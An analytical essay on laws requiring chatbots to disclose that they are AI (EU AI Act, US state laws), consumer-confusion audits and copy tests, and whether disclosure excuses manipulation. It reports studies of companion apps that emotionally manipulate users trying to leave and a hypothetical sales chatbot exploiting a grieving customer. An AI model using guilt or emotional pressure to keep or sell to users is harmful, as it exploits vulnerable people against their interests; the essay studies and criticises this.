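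The campaign group Public Citizen adds that users are not to blame for the mistake. Its report *Chatbots Are Not People* argues that companies' design choices have produced chatbots fluent enough "to pose as people". If a company's design creates the false impression, it seems fair to make the company correct it.

The correction costs almost nothing because it takes only a line of text, and it is easy to check. An inspector can open the chatbot and look for the notice, whereas she would need the operator's contracts to discover that a publisher had paid for a recommendation. She also does not have to decide what the best answer to a question would have been, which was the problem with the FTC's proposal. The company can still offer any lawful opinion, because the rule only requires it to add one true sentence.

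A label can still fail to inform users if everything after it contradicts it. Public Citizen's *Model State Law*, a draft for state legislators, would require clear notice whenever a chatbot may mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human. Even with the notice, a company would break the law if the consumer "may otherwise reasonably believe" that she is dealing with a human. This is a narrow version of the net-impression test, and it would cover a chatbot that displays a label but then talks about its children.

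### Article 50 of the AI Act

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are interacting with AI. Providers are the companies that put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name. They may omit the notice only for some law-enforcement systems, or when it is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with a machine.

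That person is the average consumer of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the two laws consistently. Under the Directive, this standard helps to decide whether a practice misleads people, but under Article 50(1) it decides only whether a company can skip the notice. The company must show that it qualifies for this exception. A company that wrongly skips the notice breaks the rule even if no user was fooled or bought anything.

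The Commission asks providers to work out what is obvious in two steps. A provider first identifies the people likely to use the system, including foreseeable users it did not have in mind. It then considers how well-informed and observant an average member of that audience is. The expected level of awareness is lower if the audience includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities, and can be higher if it consists of professionals. The exception applies only where "almost no doubt" remains. In the Commission's view, people's general awareness that chatbots exist does not show that they recognize one when they encounter it.

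The exception covers, for example, computer-controlled characters in a single-player video game and a code-review assistant available only to professional developers. It does not cover a helpdesk chatbot whose replies people may mistake for a human's. The Commission says a provider cannot rely on the exception when the public can use the system and its nature is less obvious to vulnerable users. This protects vulnerable users more readily than the Directive's clause on vulnerable groups, which has stricter conditions.

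On this reading, almost every consumer chatbot needs a label, even a famous one. A company could object that the article refers to a reasonably well-informed person, and that the Commission has come close to using the least informed person in the audience instead. The guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide. Until then, few companies are likely to leave out a one-sentence label when the fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

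The notice must reach people no later than their first interaction. The Commission thinks one prominent notice will usually be enough, partly because people stop noticing banners that appear too often. It expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as financial or health advice, conversations with children, and companion chatbots (used for friendship or romance). The system must also disclose what it is when a user asks or seems unsure. A clause in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the system an "assistant" or stating only that it "uses LLMs" (large language models).

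These duties, including the duty to tell users they are talking to a machine, have applied to both old and new systems since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect a few days earlier, did not delay them. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), it moved the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. Within Article 50, it delayed only the duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, giving systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* gives a further date of 2 February 2027 for making watermark detection tools work with one another.

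### When American states require a notice

American states disagree about whether a company should have to label a chatbot that is unlikely to fool anyone. California's bot law of 2019, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, requires the most proof. It prohibits using a bot online with intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive her about the content of the communication and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Liability therefore depends on what the bot's user intended, rather than on what a reasonable person would believe. Clearly disclosing the bot's artificial identity removes liability, and the disclosure need not be repeated. *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have amended the law, but a committee held the bill back in August 2025.

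The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) applies the ordinary consumer-law standard. A business must give clear and conspicuous notice if its chatbot "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into thinking it is human. The law resembles Public Citizen's model but lacks the extra condition for chatbots that seem human despite the label, and it requires only one notice.

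The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) takes a similar approach to companion chatbots. The operator must give notice if a reasonable person "would be misled", a slightly harder test to meet than Maine's "may". If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose the AI whether or not anyone would be misled. It must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version would have required operators to notify every user at the start and every three hours.

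The reasonable-person test may make less difference than it seems. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure* (2025) says the California law does not explain how to apply the test, and suggests that companies consider disclosing even if they think many users will realize they are talking to a machine. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Writing about Maine, the law firm Verrill (2025) likewise expects many businesses to disclose in all cases. Adding a label would usually be cheaper for a company than arguing about what reasonable people believe, even if it could win the argument.

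New York and Washington require the notice even if no one would be confused without it. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), a section of the state's business law, requires the operator of an AI companion to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a notice at the start and every three hours, or every hour if the operator knows the user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. Washington treats any breach as an unfair or deceptive act, so a state lawyer need not show that a missing notice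 misled anyone.

Utah, by contrast, has narrowed its disclosure law. The original law made every business in a licensed occupation disclose generative AI at the outset. According to Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law*, the senator who sponsored it concluded that it covered too many businesses whose use of AI posed no significant harm. Since the 2025 amendments, licensed businesses have had to volunteer this information only in "high-risk" interactions. Otherwise, businesses must disclose AI only if a consumer makes "a clear and unambiguous request" to know whether she is dealing with a human. Neither duty depends on whether a reasonable person would have been fooled. The Utah Legislature's text (2025) requires the high-risk disclosure at the start of the interaction and sets no interval for repeating it. It also protects a company from enforcement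 if its AI identifies itself clearly from the outset.

Utah's rule relies on the consumer to ask whether she is dealing with a machine, which she will only do if she already suspects it. This is a poor way to correct a false belief, since the people who most need correcting are the least likely to ask. But it avoids telling millions of people what they already know, a practice that the states requiring reminders have to defend.

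### Whether to keep reminding people

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts a dozen states with laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, although most take effect only in 2027. Some require one disclosure, and others repeated or persistent notices. Suicides linked to chatbots, and the lawsuits that followed, gave legislators a strong reason to act, but it is less clear that reminders were the right response.

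In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025), New York Assemblymember Alex Bores defended reminding users that a chatbot is an AI. He accepted that users know this, but said they still start to treat it as human and have feelings about it. A reminder, he said, "interrupts that process". Washington's legislators also worried that companion chatbots were more likely to blur the distinction between human and machine for minors.

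Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued against mandatory reminders in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports that they cite several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots knew their companions were not human and became strongly attached anyway. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is a machine and will not judge them or spread what they say. A reminder could therefore encourage them to confide more and strengthen the attachment, since confiding makes people feel closer.

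They also fear that reminders could hurt people. A person who feels supported only by a chatbot may feel lonelier when a notice tells her that it isn't human, a fact that already saddens some users. They warn that in the most extreme cases a reminder could encourage thoughts of suicide as a way of joining the chatbot in its own reality. Campos-Castillo says that a young person who died by suicide had written in a final message of wanting to join a chatbot.

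The studies of attachment directly address whether knowing the truth prevents it, and suggest that it does not. The evidence for the claim about harm is less direct. That claim is mostly an inference from how lonely users feel, and the final message shows that the wish existed but not that a reminder caused it. The researchers accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts. They want research on when to send and pause them and, according to Michigan State University (2026), on how best to word them.

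Bores's argument never depended on users forgetting that they were talking to a machine. He wants reminders to interrupt users' attachment to it, which they might do even if they tell users nothing new. This hope is reasonable, but it makes the reminder a health measure, which legislators should judge by whether people become less dependent. Laestadius says that current evidence does not support the idea that they do. The deception argument justifies the first notice, and perhaps further ones for young children or confused users, but it can't justify repeatedly reminding a lonely adult who knew from the start that she was talking to a machine.

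Wording and timing could reduce the risk. An earlier bill in the New York State Senate would have made AI companions announce, in large bold capitals if in writing, that they were "unable to feel human emotion". The enacted law leaves this out, which was probably wise. California's reminder to minors also advises them to take a break, which at least gives them something to do. Adults in New York and Washington see a repeat reminder only after three hours of continuous conversation, so most users may seldom see one, which would limit any benefit as well as the risk.

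The Commission's advice is harder to reconcile with the researchers' warning. The Commission considers reminders likely to be necessary in long, sensitive conversations where users may express distress, but these are the conversations in which Laestadius and Campos-Castillo most fear reminders. A small permanent label might satisfy both, since it would keep the information available without interrupting someone in the middle of a confession. The Commission already suggests persistent badges as one technique. Bores would presumably be dissatisfied, because a label that nobody notices would not interrupt the user.

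### The paid book with a label on it

Suppose the shopping chatbot's operator follows all this advice. A notice reading "You are interacting with an AI system" stays above the text box throughout, and the chatbot confirms that it is a machine whenever anyone asks, but it still recommends the paid book.

In Europe, the operator has complied with Article 50(1), which requires it to tell users they are dealing with a machine but does not require it to disclose the payment. The woman does not learn about the publisher from the label. The European Commission stresses that other consumer law still applies, so the operator could lose under the Directive for hiding a paid ranking or its commercial intent. The AI Act also bans certain manipulative techniques, whether or not the system is labelled.

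The American laws produce similar results. Under California's 2019 law, the label removes any liability under that section, even if the operator knowingly deceives her about why it chose the book. The label also satisfies Maine's requirement. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 226* defines high-risk interactions to include personalized recommendations that people could reasonably rely on for significant personal decisions. A recommendation of a present for her father is unlikely to qualify. A pension recommendation from a licensed adviser's chatbot probably would, but the law would require the adviser to disclose the use of AI, not any commission from the pension company.

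The companion laws mostly do not cover shopping chatbots. Tobey and colleagues found exceptions for business uses in every state but Hawaii. Washington's exception for customer service does not apply if the bot sustains a relationship across conversations and is likely to produce an emotional response. A bookselling chatbot that remembered the father's illness and asked about him every week might lose the exception. The operator would then have to remind the woman every three hours that she was not talking to a human, but would still not have to tell her about the publisher.

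The AI notice might even increase the operator's sales. Some people probably assume that software has no stake in what they buy, so learning that no salesperson is involved could make them trust the recommendation more. A copy test could check this by comparing responses to the recommendation with and without the notice. If the notice made more people believe that the book best suited the request, it would have corrected the false belief that they were dealing with a person but encouraged a false belief about the book.

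Supporters can fairly reply that they never claimed the label would prevent every kind of deception. If the chatbot had called itself Anna, shown a photograph and claimed to have cried over the last chapter, the label would have corrected a mistake that mattered to the woman's decision. That is a good reason to require the label, but it doesn't show that a labelled chatbot is honest.

The Commission goes further for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings and purchases. It wants them to disclose both that they are artificial and "the person on whose behalf they are acting". This would probably not expose the publisher, even if the chatbot also ordered the book. The rule makes most sense for an agent dealing with outsiders, such as one that telephones a restaurant for its owner. An agent that buys books for the woman would presumably name her as the person it acts for,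 and its operator could disclose this without mentioning that the publisher had paid to influence the choice.

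## The view that companies must show that users understood

A company satisfies a labelling law by putting the notice on the screen, whether or not anyone understands it. On a more demanding view, compliance should depend on what users know when they act on an answer. The operator of the shopping chatbot could tell people about the publisher's payment however it liked, or stop taking the money, but it would have to show that enough of its customers correctly understood what they were getting.

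The law professor Lauren Willis set out the general idea in *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015), which compares standards for consumer comprehension to emissions standards. James Grimmelmann, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, uses a factory to explain the comparison. A regulator can order the factory to install a smokestack scrubber, or order it to cut emissions by 60% and let the owners choose the method. A rule that prescribes a disclosure is like the order to install the scrubber, because a company can obey it even if no one understands the disclosure.

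*Customer Confusion Audits* (Willis, Hastak and King, 2018), a report for Australia's financial regulator, describes how such a system might work. In a confusion audit, independent experts would test a random sample of a company's customers on a few key facts, such as what a product costs and what it will not do. The company would be liable if the share of customers who got those facts wrong exceeded a set limit, called a confusion cap. The US Food and Drug Administration already has a similar rule for drugs. Before a company can sell a drug widely without a prescription, it must show in a trial of over-the-counter sales that real customers understand the directions.

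### Why judge the result

Willis and colleagues have little faith in prescribed disclosures. In one experiment they cite, a redesigned mortgage form helped people tell whether a loan had a fixed rate, but the improvement disappeared when the experimenter chatted idly while they read. When American regulators stopped banks from charging certain overdraft fees unless customers opted in, many banks confused and harassed their customers into opting in. In a more successful experiment, researchers added a slider to a credit card website that showed the fee for transferring a balance of any size, and the share of people who knew there was a fee rose from about a third to nearly three-fifths. A company that had to get its customers' answers right might think of adding a slider, but a regulator drafting a disclosure rule probably would not.

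Willis also argues in *Deception by Design* that if deceiving customers is profitable, a system that designs sales messages only to maximize profit will end up deceiving them, even if nobody at the company wants it to. A shopping chatbot tuned to sell books might learn to describe sponsored books in ways that make people forget they are sponsored, and there would be no incriminating email to find. If the company were liable for its customers' false beliefs, it would have a reason to make the system maximize profit only in ways that leave customers with accurate beliefs.

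Willis thinks courts could partly do this under existing law. They could presume that a business that profits from its customers' false beliefs also caused them, unless it can point to another source. Or they could treat profiting from the confusion as unfair, whoever caused it. Under either rule, the agency or plaintiff would first have to prove that customers were mistaken, whereas the audit proposal makes the company prove that they were not. That seems fair for chatbots, because the company has the conversation records and can reach its users, while an outsider would struggle to get access to either.

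### How a copy test works

All these rules need a way to measure what people believe. In deception cases the standard tool is the copy test. (Willis and colleagues call the version with a control group a survey experiment, though some courts call it a controlled copy test.)

The researcher randomly assigns a sample of people who might use the product to two groups. One group sees the stimulus, meaning the material as customers see it. The control group sees the same material with the suspect element corrected or removed, such as the paid-book conversation with a notice of the payment added.

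Both groups answer the same questions, starting with open ones such as "Why do you think the chatbot suggested this book?" The answers show what people already have in mind, but someone who assumes that nobody paid for the recommendation may not think to mention it. A closed question, such as "Did anyone pay for this recommendation?" with the answers yes, no and don't know, will reveal that assumption. It will also suggest the idea of payment to people and tempt some of them to guess. Researchers therefore ask the closed questions last, so that they cannot affect the open answers. The FTC approved this sequence in *Telebrands* (2005).

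The last step is to subtract one group's rate of mistaken answers from the other's. In any survey, some people guess, misread the question or pay no attention, and some already hold mistaken ideas that the company did nothing to create. Random assignment should spread these people about evenly between the groups, so the difference estimates how many people the suspect element misled.

Suppose researchers show a shopping chatbot to 200 of its users, and 90 of them (45%) wrongly say that its recommendations are unpaid. Another 200 users see a control version with a clear notice, and 30 of them (15%) make the same mistake. The net figure is 30 percentage points. With groups of this size, chance could account for eight or nine points either way, so the true figure is probably between 21 and 39 points. The operator would have great difficulty explaining away a difference that large.

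Whether the 15% counts depends on the legal theory. In a deception case it doesn't, because those people were wrong even with the notice. An audit has no control group, so it would count all 45% of the original chatbot's users who were mistaken, wherever they got the idea. Under a 10% cap, even the version with the notice would fail. Some of the 15% would be careless answers, which an audit would have to catch in other ways, such as by asking questions with obvious answers. If the share was still too high, the operator would have to find a better notice or give up the payments. Giving up the payments would make the mistaken users' belief true, and Willis and colleagues expressly want companies to be able to change a product to fit what customers already believe.

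### How many people must be misled

In its 1983 statement, the FTC treats a material practice as deceptive if it misleads a "significant minority of reasonable consumers", but it has never set a number for that minority. Preston and Richards (1986), in *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising*, collected the shares of misled consumers reported in older cases, and Willis and colleagues give the figure for *Telebrands*.

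| Case | Alleged message | Share who took it | FTC's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rhodes Pharmacal* (1952) | A pill treats arthritis | 9% | Deceptive |
| *Benrus Watch* (1964) | The price on the ticket is the usual retail price | 14% | Deceptive |
| *Firestone* (1972) | Tyres are safe under all conditions | 10–15% | Deceptive |
| *Bristol-Myers* (1975) | An antiperspirant leaves no residue | 2–4% | Message not conveyed |
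| *Thompson Medical* (1984) | A pain-relief cream contains aspirin | 17–38% | Deceptive |
| *Telebrands* (2005) | An electronic belt trims and firms the stomach | 10.5% | Deceptive |

Firestone had offered the survey in its own defence because 85% of the people interviewed did not take the ad to mean what the FTC alleged. The appeals court focused on the rest, and found it hard to overturn the agency "if the ad thus misled 15% (or 10%) of the buying public".

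*Telebrands* is probably the most useful of these cases for AI. The advertisements showed trim models and mentioned other companies' infomercials for similar belts. Viewers inferred from what they had seen elsewhere that the belt would firm their stomachs, although the advertisements did not promise this. A chatbot that doesn't disclose payments could benefit in the same way when its competitors advertise impartial assistants, because users may assume that it is impartial too.

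Willis and colleagues conclude that courts usually want at least roughly 10%, though a federal court found 11% too few in a false-advertising suit between two importers. They suspect that the figure reflects statistical limits more than any view about how much deception is tolerable. In a typical test with 200 people in each group, the margin of error is at most about ten points, so a smaller net result may be hard to distinguish from zero. If so, that is a poor reason to apply the figure to a company with millions of users, because testing 2,000 people in each group would reduce the margin to about three points. A court that still excused a net 8% would then need another justification.

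The share of misled users needed to find deception could depend on the stakes. Two commissioners who opposed the 1983 statement thought that 20% or 25% would generally be enough, and that a smaller share might be enough where the mistake could cause physical injury or a large financial loss. This makes sense for chatbots, since the same system may recommend a history book and discuss heart medication.

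The advertising industry once sponsored research suggesting that all these figures were too low. Jacob Jacoby and colleagues showed 2,700 people in shopping malls short television clips and asked true-or-false questions about them. About 30% of the answers were wrong. If people misunderstand that much of everything they watch, a company that misleads 15% of its audience seems to cause less misunderstanding than television usually does.

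Preston and Richards reply that the study tested whether people understood a message, while the legal question is whether the message left them with a false belief about the product. Someone who believes a false advertisement may have understood it perfectly. The rest of the objection is a good argument for using a control group, since ordinary misunderstanding should occur in both groups and cancel out. The true-or-false format probably also accounts for some of the 30%, because people who guess will be wrong half the time.

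### When the FTC can do without a survey

For most of the FTC's history, its commissioners usually decided what an advertisement meant by reading it, without measuring how consumers understood it. Preston and Richards cite a study of 3,337 FTC cases from 1916 to 1973, 87% of which showed no sign of tangible evidence beyond the advertisements themselves.

*Kraft v. FTC* (1992) is the leading case on whether the FTC may still interpret an advertisement without a survey. Kraft had advertised that each slice of its processed cheese was made from five ounces of milk, and had stressed children's need for calcium. About 30% of the calcium is lost in processing. The FTC held that the advertisements implied that a slice had as much calcium as the milk, and Kraft objected that the agency had no survey showing this. The federal appeals court sided with the FTC, holding that the agency may rely on its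 own reasoned analysis, even for an implied claim, if the claim is reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement. Otherwise the FTC needs outside evidence, and it stated in *Thompson Medical* that it prefers surveys.

In the case of the paid book, the FTC could probably find without a survey that the conversation implies the book suits the woman's request. It is much less clear that the conversation implies nobody paid for the recommendation. That depends on what people assume about shopping chatbots, which the commissioners cannot learn from the transcript. The industry-wide promise in the FTC's 2026 proposal is even less apparent from the face of any one advertisement, and the agency offered little evidence of what consumers believe about it.

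Willis and colleagues object to this method more generally because judges are not typical customers. They read more attentively than most people, in a quiet room, with nothing to buy. In 1948 an appeals court considered whether shoppers would connect a "Miss Seventeen" girdle with the magazine *Seventeen*. Judge Jerome Frank, dissenting, pointed out that no "member of this court is (or resembles) a teen-age girl". Still, the method is quick and cheap, and a regulator does not need a survey to establish what "nobody paid for this" means.

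### What a test of an AI system would ask

Willis and colleagues define key facts to include limits on the benefits of a product. A payment that affects a chatbot's advice is surely one of these. An audit of the shopping chatbot might ask customers questions like the following, soon after they have finished with it:

- What was the chatbot trying to do when it named this book, and for whom? This is an open question about aims. "Find something my father would like" would be at best half right.
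- Do you know whether anyone paid for the recommendation? Only those who answered yes would go on to say who had paid and whether the money could have changed which book they saw.
- If a stranger had typed the same request, would she have got the same answer? If not, what did the chatbot know about you that made the difference? A customer who thought everyone saw the same description would be wrong if the chatbot had called the book consoling because of her father's illness.

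The second question begins with "Do you know" to discourage guessing. It also helps separate people who hold a false belief from people who have no belief, a distinction that decided *Leonard Porter*. An audit could count both groups as confused, because people who don't know whether anyone paid can't allow for the payment either. The distinction still matters in a deception case, but it may be less clear than it seems. In research that Willis and colleagues cite, people saw patients' ratings of doctors, and when a doctor's trustworthiness score was missing, they treated that doctor, on average, like an average doctor. Users who hear nothing about payments may similarly assume that the chatbot is like others they know.

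A bigger difficulty is that researchers have no fixed advertisement to test. The chatbot may describe the same book differently to every customer, and researchers can't find a second woman with the same father, the same history of conversations and the same mood that evening. A copy test of one transcript is good evidence about that transcript, but testing a fair sample of thousands would take a lot of work.

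Courts have faced a similar problem with unrecorded sales pitches. Willis and colleagues report that courts have accepted surveys of the customers instead, reasonably assuming that people who bought the product got their ideas about it from the pitch. The same approach would work for chatbots. Each customer would answer questions about her own conversation, so nobody would have to recreate it. The operator should also have a record of what its chatbot told her, which would help explain a bad result.

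Updates can unintentionally change how a chatbot presents its recommendations, so a good test result for one version is weak evidence about the next. The operator would have to test continuously, perhaps by putting one or two questions to a small random share of customers and keeping separate results for each version. It would also have to compare groups of customers, because an overall error rate of 8% could include a group in which half are wrong. In Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026), Willis warns that companies can now divide consumers up and deceive "all these little groups in slightly different ways".

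### Cost, gaming and the pass mark

The survey's own cost is a weak objection, at least for large companies. Willis and colleagues quote $10 to $20 per completed response from a nationally representative online sample, so the invented test above would have cost $4,000 to $8,000 at 2018 prices, plus the expert's fee. The FTC has also accepted cheaper methods. In *ECM BioFilms* (2015), a case about an additive that supposedly made plastic biodegradable, the agency had to establish how quickly people expected "biodegradable" plastic to break down. It accepted internet users answering a single question through Google's survey service as a suitable sample of American adults. Cost is a stronger objection for a small bookshop that rents its chatbot, but the law could reasonably exempt the shop or let the supplier do the testing.

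Gaming is a more worrying problem, and companies already game detailed rules. Willis argues, in an abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Lauren Willis Article on Ordering Firms to Eradicate Their Own Fraud*, that they can comply meticulously with an order about the design of their marketing and still deceive people. A standard based on results would prevent this, but companies could game it in other ways. A shop would explain things more carefully on a day when researchers were questioning customers outside. A chatbot's operator could be far more selective, showing the notice only to the users it expects to be tested. The experts would therefore have to choose the sample themselves, after the conversations had ended.

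Coaching users for the test is less of a concern. If the operator repeatedly tells its customers that publishers pay for recommendations, they will know it, which is the goal. But an operator might also tell everyone that any answer could be sponsored, and its customers would then pass the test without being able to tell a sponsored book from an unsponsored one. To prevent this, the sample should include people who received unpaid recommendations, and "yes, somebody paid" should count as a wrong answer for them.

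Any pass mark will be somewhat arbitrary. Willis and colleagues consider setting the cap on the error rate at the point where the costs of further improvement exceed the benefits, but conclude that nobody could calculate it. They also consider matching the best performers in the market, which shows what is achievable but does little good if the whole market is confusing. The simplest option, in their view, is to start with a generous cap, perhaps 50%, and lower it over time, possibly with penalties that rise with the error rate. This would suit chatbots because nobody yet knows what a good score would be.

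The most serious objection is that people can pass a quiz and still not use what they know. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that the tests used in litigation are shallow. Test takers typically have to say whether a credit card charges a fee, not work out the fee or choose between two cards. The woman buying for her father might correctly answer that the publisher had paid, even if she never thought of it while the chatbot was telling her how much he would enjoy the chapter on Robespierre.

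Grimmelmann's review describes another kind of standard in Willis's work, which tests whether customers end up with products that suit them. This would avoid the problem and may be practical for overdrafts. For books and most other advice, though, somebody would have to decide which recommendation was right, and the FTC's "worse output" test has already shown that this can go badly.

A better test would more closely resemble the decision. Researchers could let customers choose between the sponsored book and a few unsponsored ones, with and without a notice, and see whether those who know about the payment choose differently. The results would still be hard to interpret, because a customer may know about the payment, take it into account and still want the book. There is also little evidence yet on how well such standards work. In *Consumer-Facing Competition Remedies*, Willis prefers them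 to remedies that have already failed, but concedes that in competition law their effectiveness "remains to be seen".

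## The view that disclosure does not excuse manipulation

A customer could answer every question in such a test correctly and still have a complaint. Suppose the woman has told the shopping chatbot that her father is dying. A notice beside the paid book reads: "The publisher pays us to recommend this title, and our chatbot uses emotional appeals to sell it." The chatbot then tells her that this may be his last birthday and that she will not forgive herself for arriving without a present. She knows that the chatbot is a machine, that the publisher pays its operator, and that it is appealing to her emotions to sell the book. She buys it anyway, because knowing this does not make the thought of her father's last birthday any less painful.

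Some people think the operator has wronged the user despite the notice. They think the fault lies in how the influence works on a person, and that telling her about it helps only if she can then do something about it. For some methods, no amount of understanding would be enough.

### What makes influence manipulative

The notice matters most if manipulation is essentially hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly. If manipulation is wrong because it is hidden, full disclosure removes the wrong. In their fuller definition, the manipulator works by "targeting and exploiting" weaknesses in how a person decides, so full disclosure would have to reveal that too. A label reading "AI" does not reveal it, but the notice beside the book does.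 Their account therefore implies that the chatbot is no longer manipulating the daughter, which is hard to accept when neither its words nor their effect on her has changed.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, also think that manipulation probably has to be covert, but they don't treat disclosure as enough to make influence persuasion. They call it persuasion only if the person knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it, and coercion if she knows but does not assent. The daughter read a notice, which is not the same as assenting. But she wasn't coerced either, because they elsewhere describe coercion as leaving someone a single acceptable option, and she could have closed the window. Open emotional pressure seems to fit none of their categories.

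Their paper is more helpful on how an AI system could come to manipulate people without anyone at the company planning it. Besides covertness, they consider incentives, intent and harm. A system has an incentive to change a user's state of mind if the change would increase the reward it receives in training. If the reward rises with the length of conversations, the system has an incentive to make people reluctant to leave. They use intent to mean that the behaviour is part of a process of planning toward an objective and not an accident, which does not require a human-like mind. Harm is the most disputed of the four, since someone has to decide which changes in a person's beliefs or habits are bad.

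In *Manipulation*, the philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. This definition does not require secrecy. The mistake may be a false belief, but presumably it can also be a feeling out of all proportion to its object. If the chatbot gets the daughter to treat a paperback as a test of whether she loves her father, she is making a mistake, and the notice corrects it only if it restores her sense of proportion. This would explain why the same notice might protect a calm customer but not a grieving one. It also means that nobody can tell from the notice alone whether the operator has done anything wrong.

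The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues most explicitly that disclosure does not excuse manipulation. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), he counts an attempt to influence people as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage their capacity for reflection and deliberation. Even if a cinema announced that a film contained subliminal advertising, the audience would have no chance to think about the hidden images. He thinks frightening pictures on cigarette packets can be manipulative too, although they are in full view. In his later book, *Manipulation*, he is more cautious about definitions. He offers two accounts and doubts that any single one will cover the whole subject.

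Openness still matters to Sunstein (2025), who argues in the chapter *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2* that a convincing ethical objection to a nudge is less likely when its ends are legitimate and it is fully transparent and open to public scrutiny. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that steers people without removing options. Consent can count for more than openness. In one of Sunstein's earlier examples, an alcoholic asks his wife to use any technique she can think of, including manipulation, to help him stop drinking. He chose to be influenced, whereas the daughter only read about the influence and did not leave.

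### Default options that people know about

Experiments can partly answer whether knowing about an influence helps people resist it, and psychologists have tested this with default options. A default is the option that applies if a person does nothing, such as a pre-ticked box on a form.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating what treatment a person wants if she becomes too ill to say. The participants were Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers, aged about 50 on average. The article gives their number as both 758 and 1,027. For five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes, the form had an answer already selected. Participants were randomly assigned defaults that favoured either prolonging life or keeping the patient comfortable. Some learned about the defaults before they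 began, including the fact that another group had the opposite ones. The others learned this only after finishing. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing selected.

Without a warning, 46.9% of answers favoured comfort when comfort was the default and 30.2% when it was not, a gap of about 17 percentage points. With a warning, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%, a gap of about 10 points. When the unwarned group learned what had happened and chose again on the blank form, the gap was 11 points. The warning may have weakened the default, but more than half of the effect remained, even though people had every reason to regard the preselected answer as arbitrary. The effect among warned participants was also less certain. It was statistically significant on average across the five treatments, but individually only for dialysis.

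Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, also told people how a default was meant to influence them. In one of their seven experiments, 429 online workers could complete up to ten extra surveys for two cents each. Those who had to untick the surveys they did not want completed 9.6 on average, and those who had to tick the ones they wanted completed 7.0. Disclosing the purpose of the default made no detectable difference. The researchers also gave away hot chocolate at a university. With a sign explaining the default, 90% of people took whipped cream when it came as standard and 2% took it when they had to ask. Without the sign, 100% and 6% did.

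Their explanation is that a default makes people think first of reasons to keep it, and disclosure does not change that order. People noticed the disclosures, which changed how fair they thought the default was, but having them say why they preferred one option or the other is what reduced its influence. Other research has produced similar results. *Defaults at Work* cites several studies in which disclosure did not significantly weaken a nudge, and *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) reports that volunteering the information made people more likely to go along with a digital default.

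These experiments are good evidence that an influence can still work when people know about it, but weaker evidence that the influence is wrong. A person who does not much care about whipped cream has no reason to resist the influence, and in the study of advance directives the defaults did not affect people's overall goal for their care, on which most had firm views. Sunstein does not count ordinary defaults as manipulation if the people who set them hide nothing, because every form has to have some default.

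### Companion apps that object to goodbyes

Guilt is a better test, because designers can make a form without using it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had a language model play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps. The model said goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply.

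Five of the apps responded to 37.4% of goodbyes with emotional manipulation. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing the character as physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which its maker designed for mental wellness, used none of these tactics in 200 attempts, so a companion app can evidently function without them.

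To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could then end the conversation with a prominent button or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar short exchange and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

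| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs her | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| Demands an answer before she goes | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Grabs her arm and says she is not going | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
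| Says it has one more thing to tell her | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |

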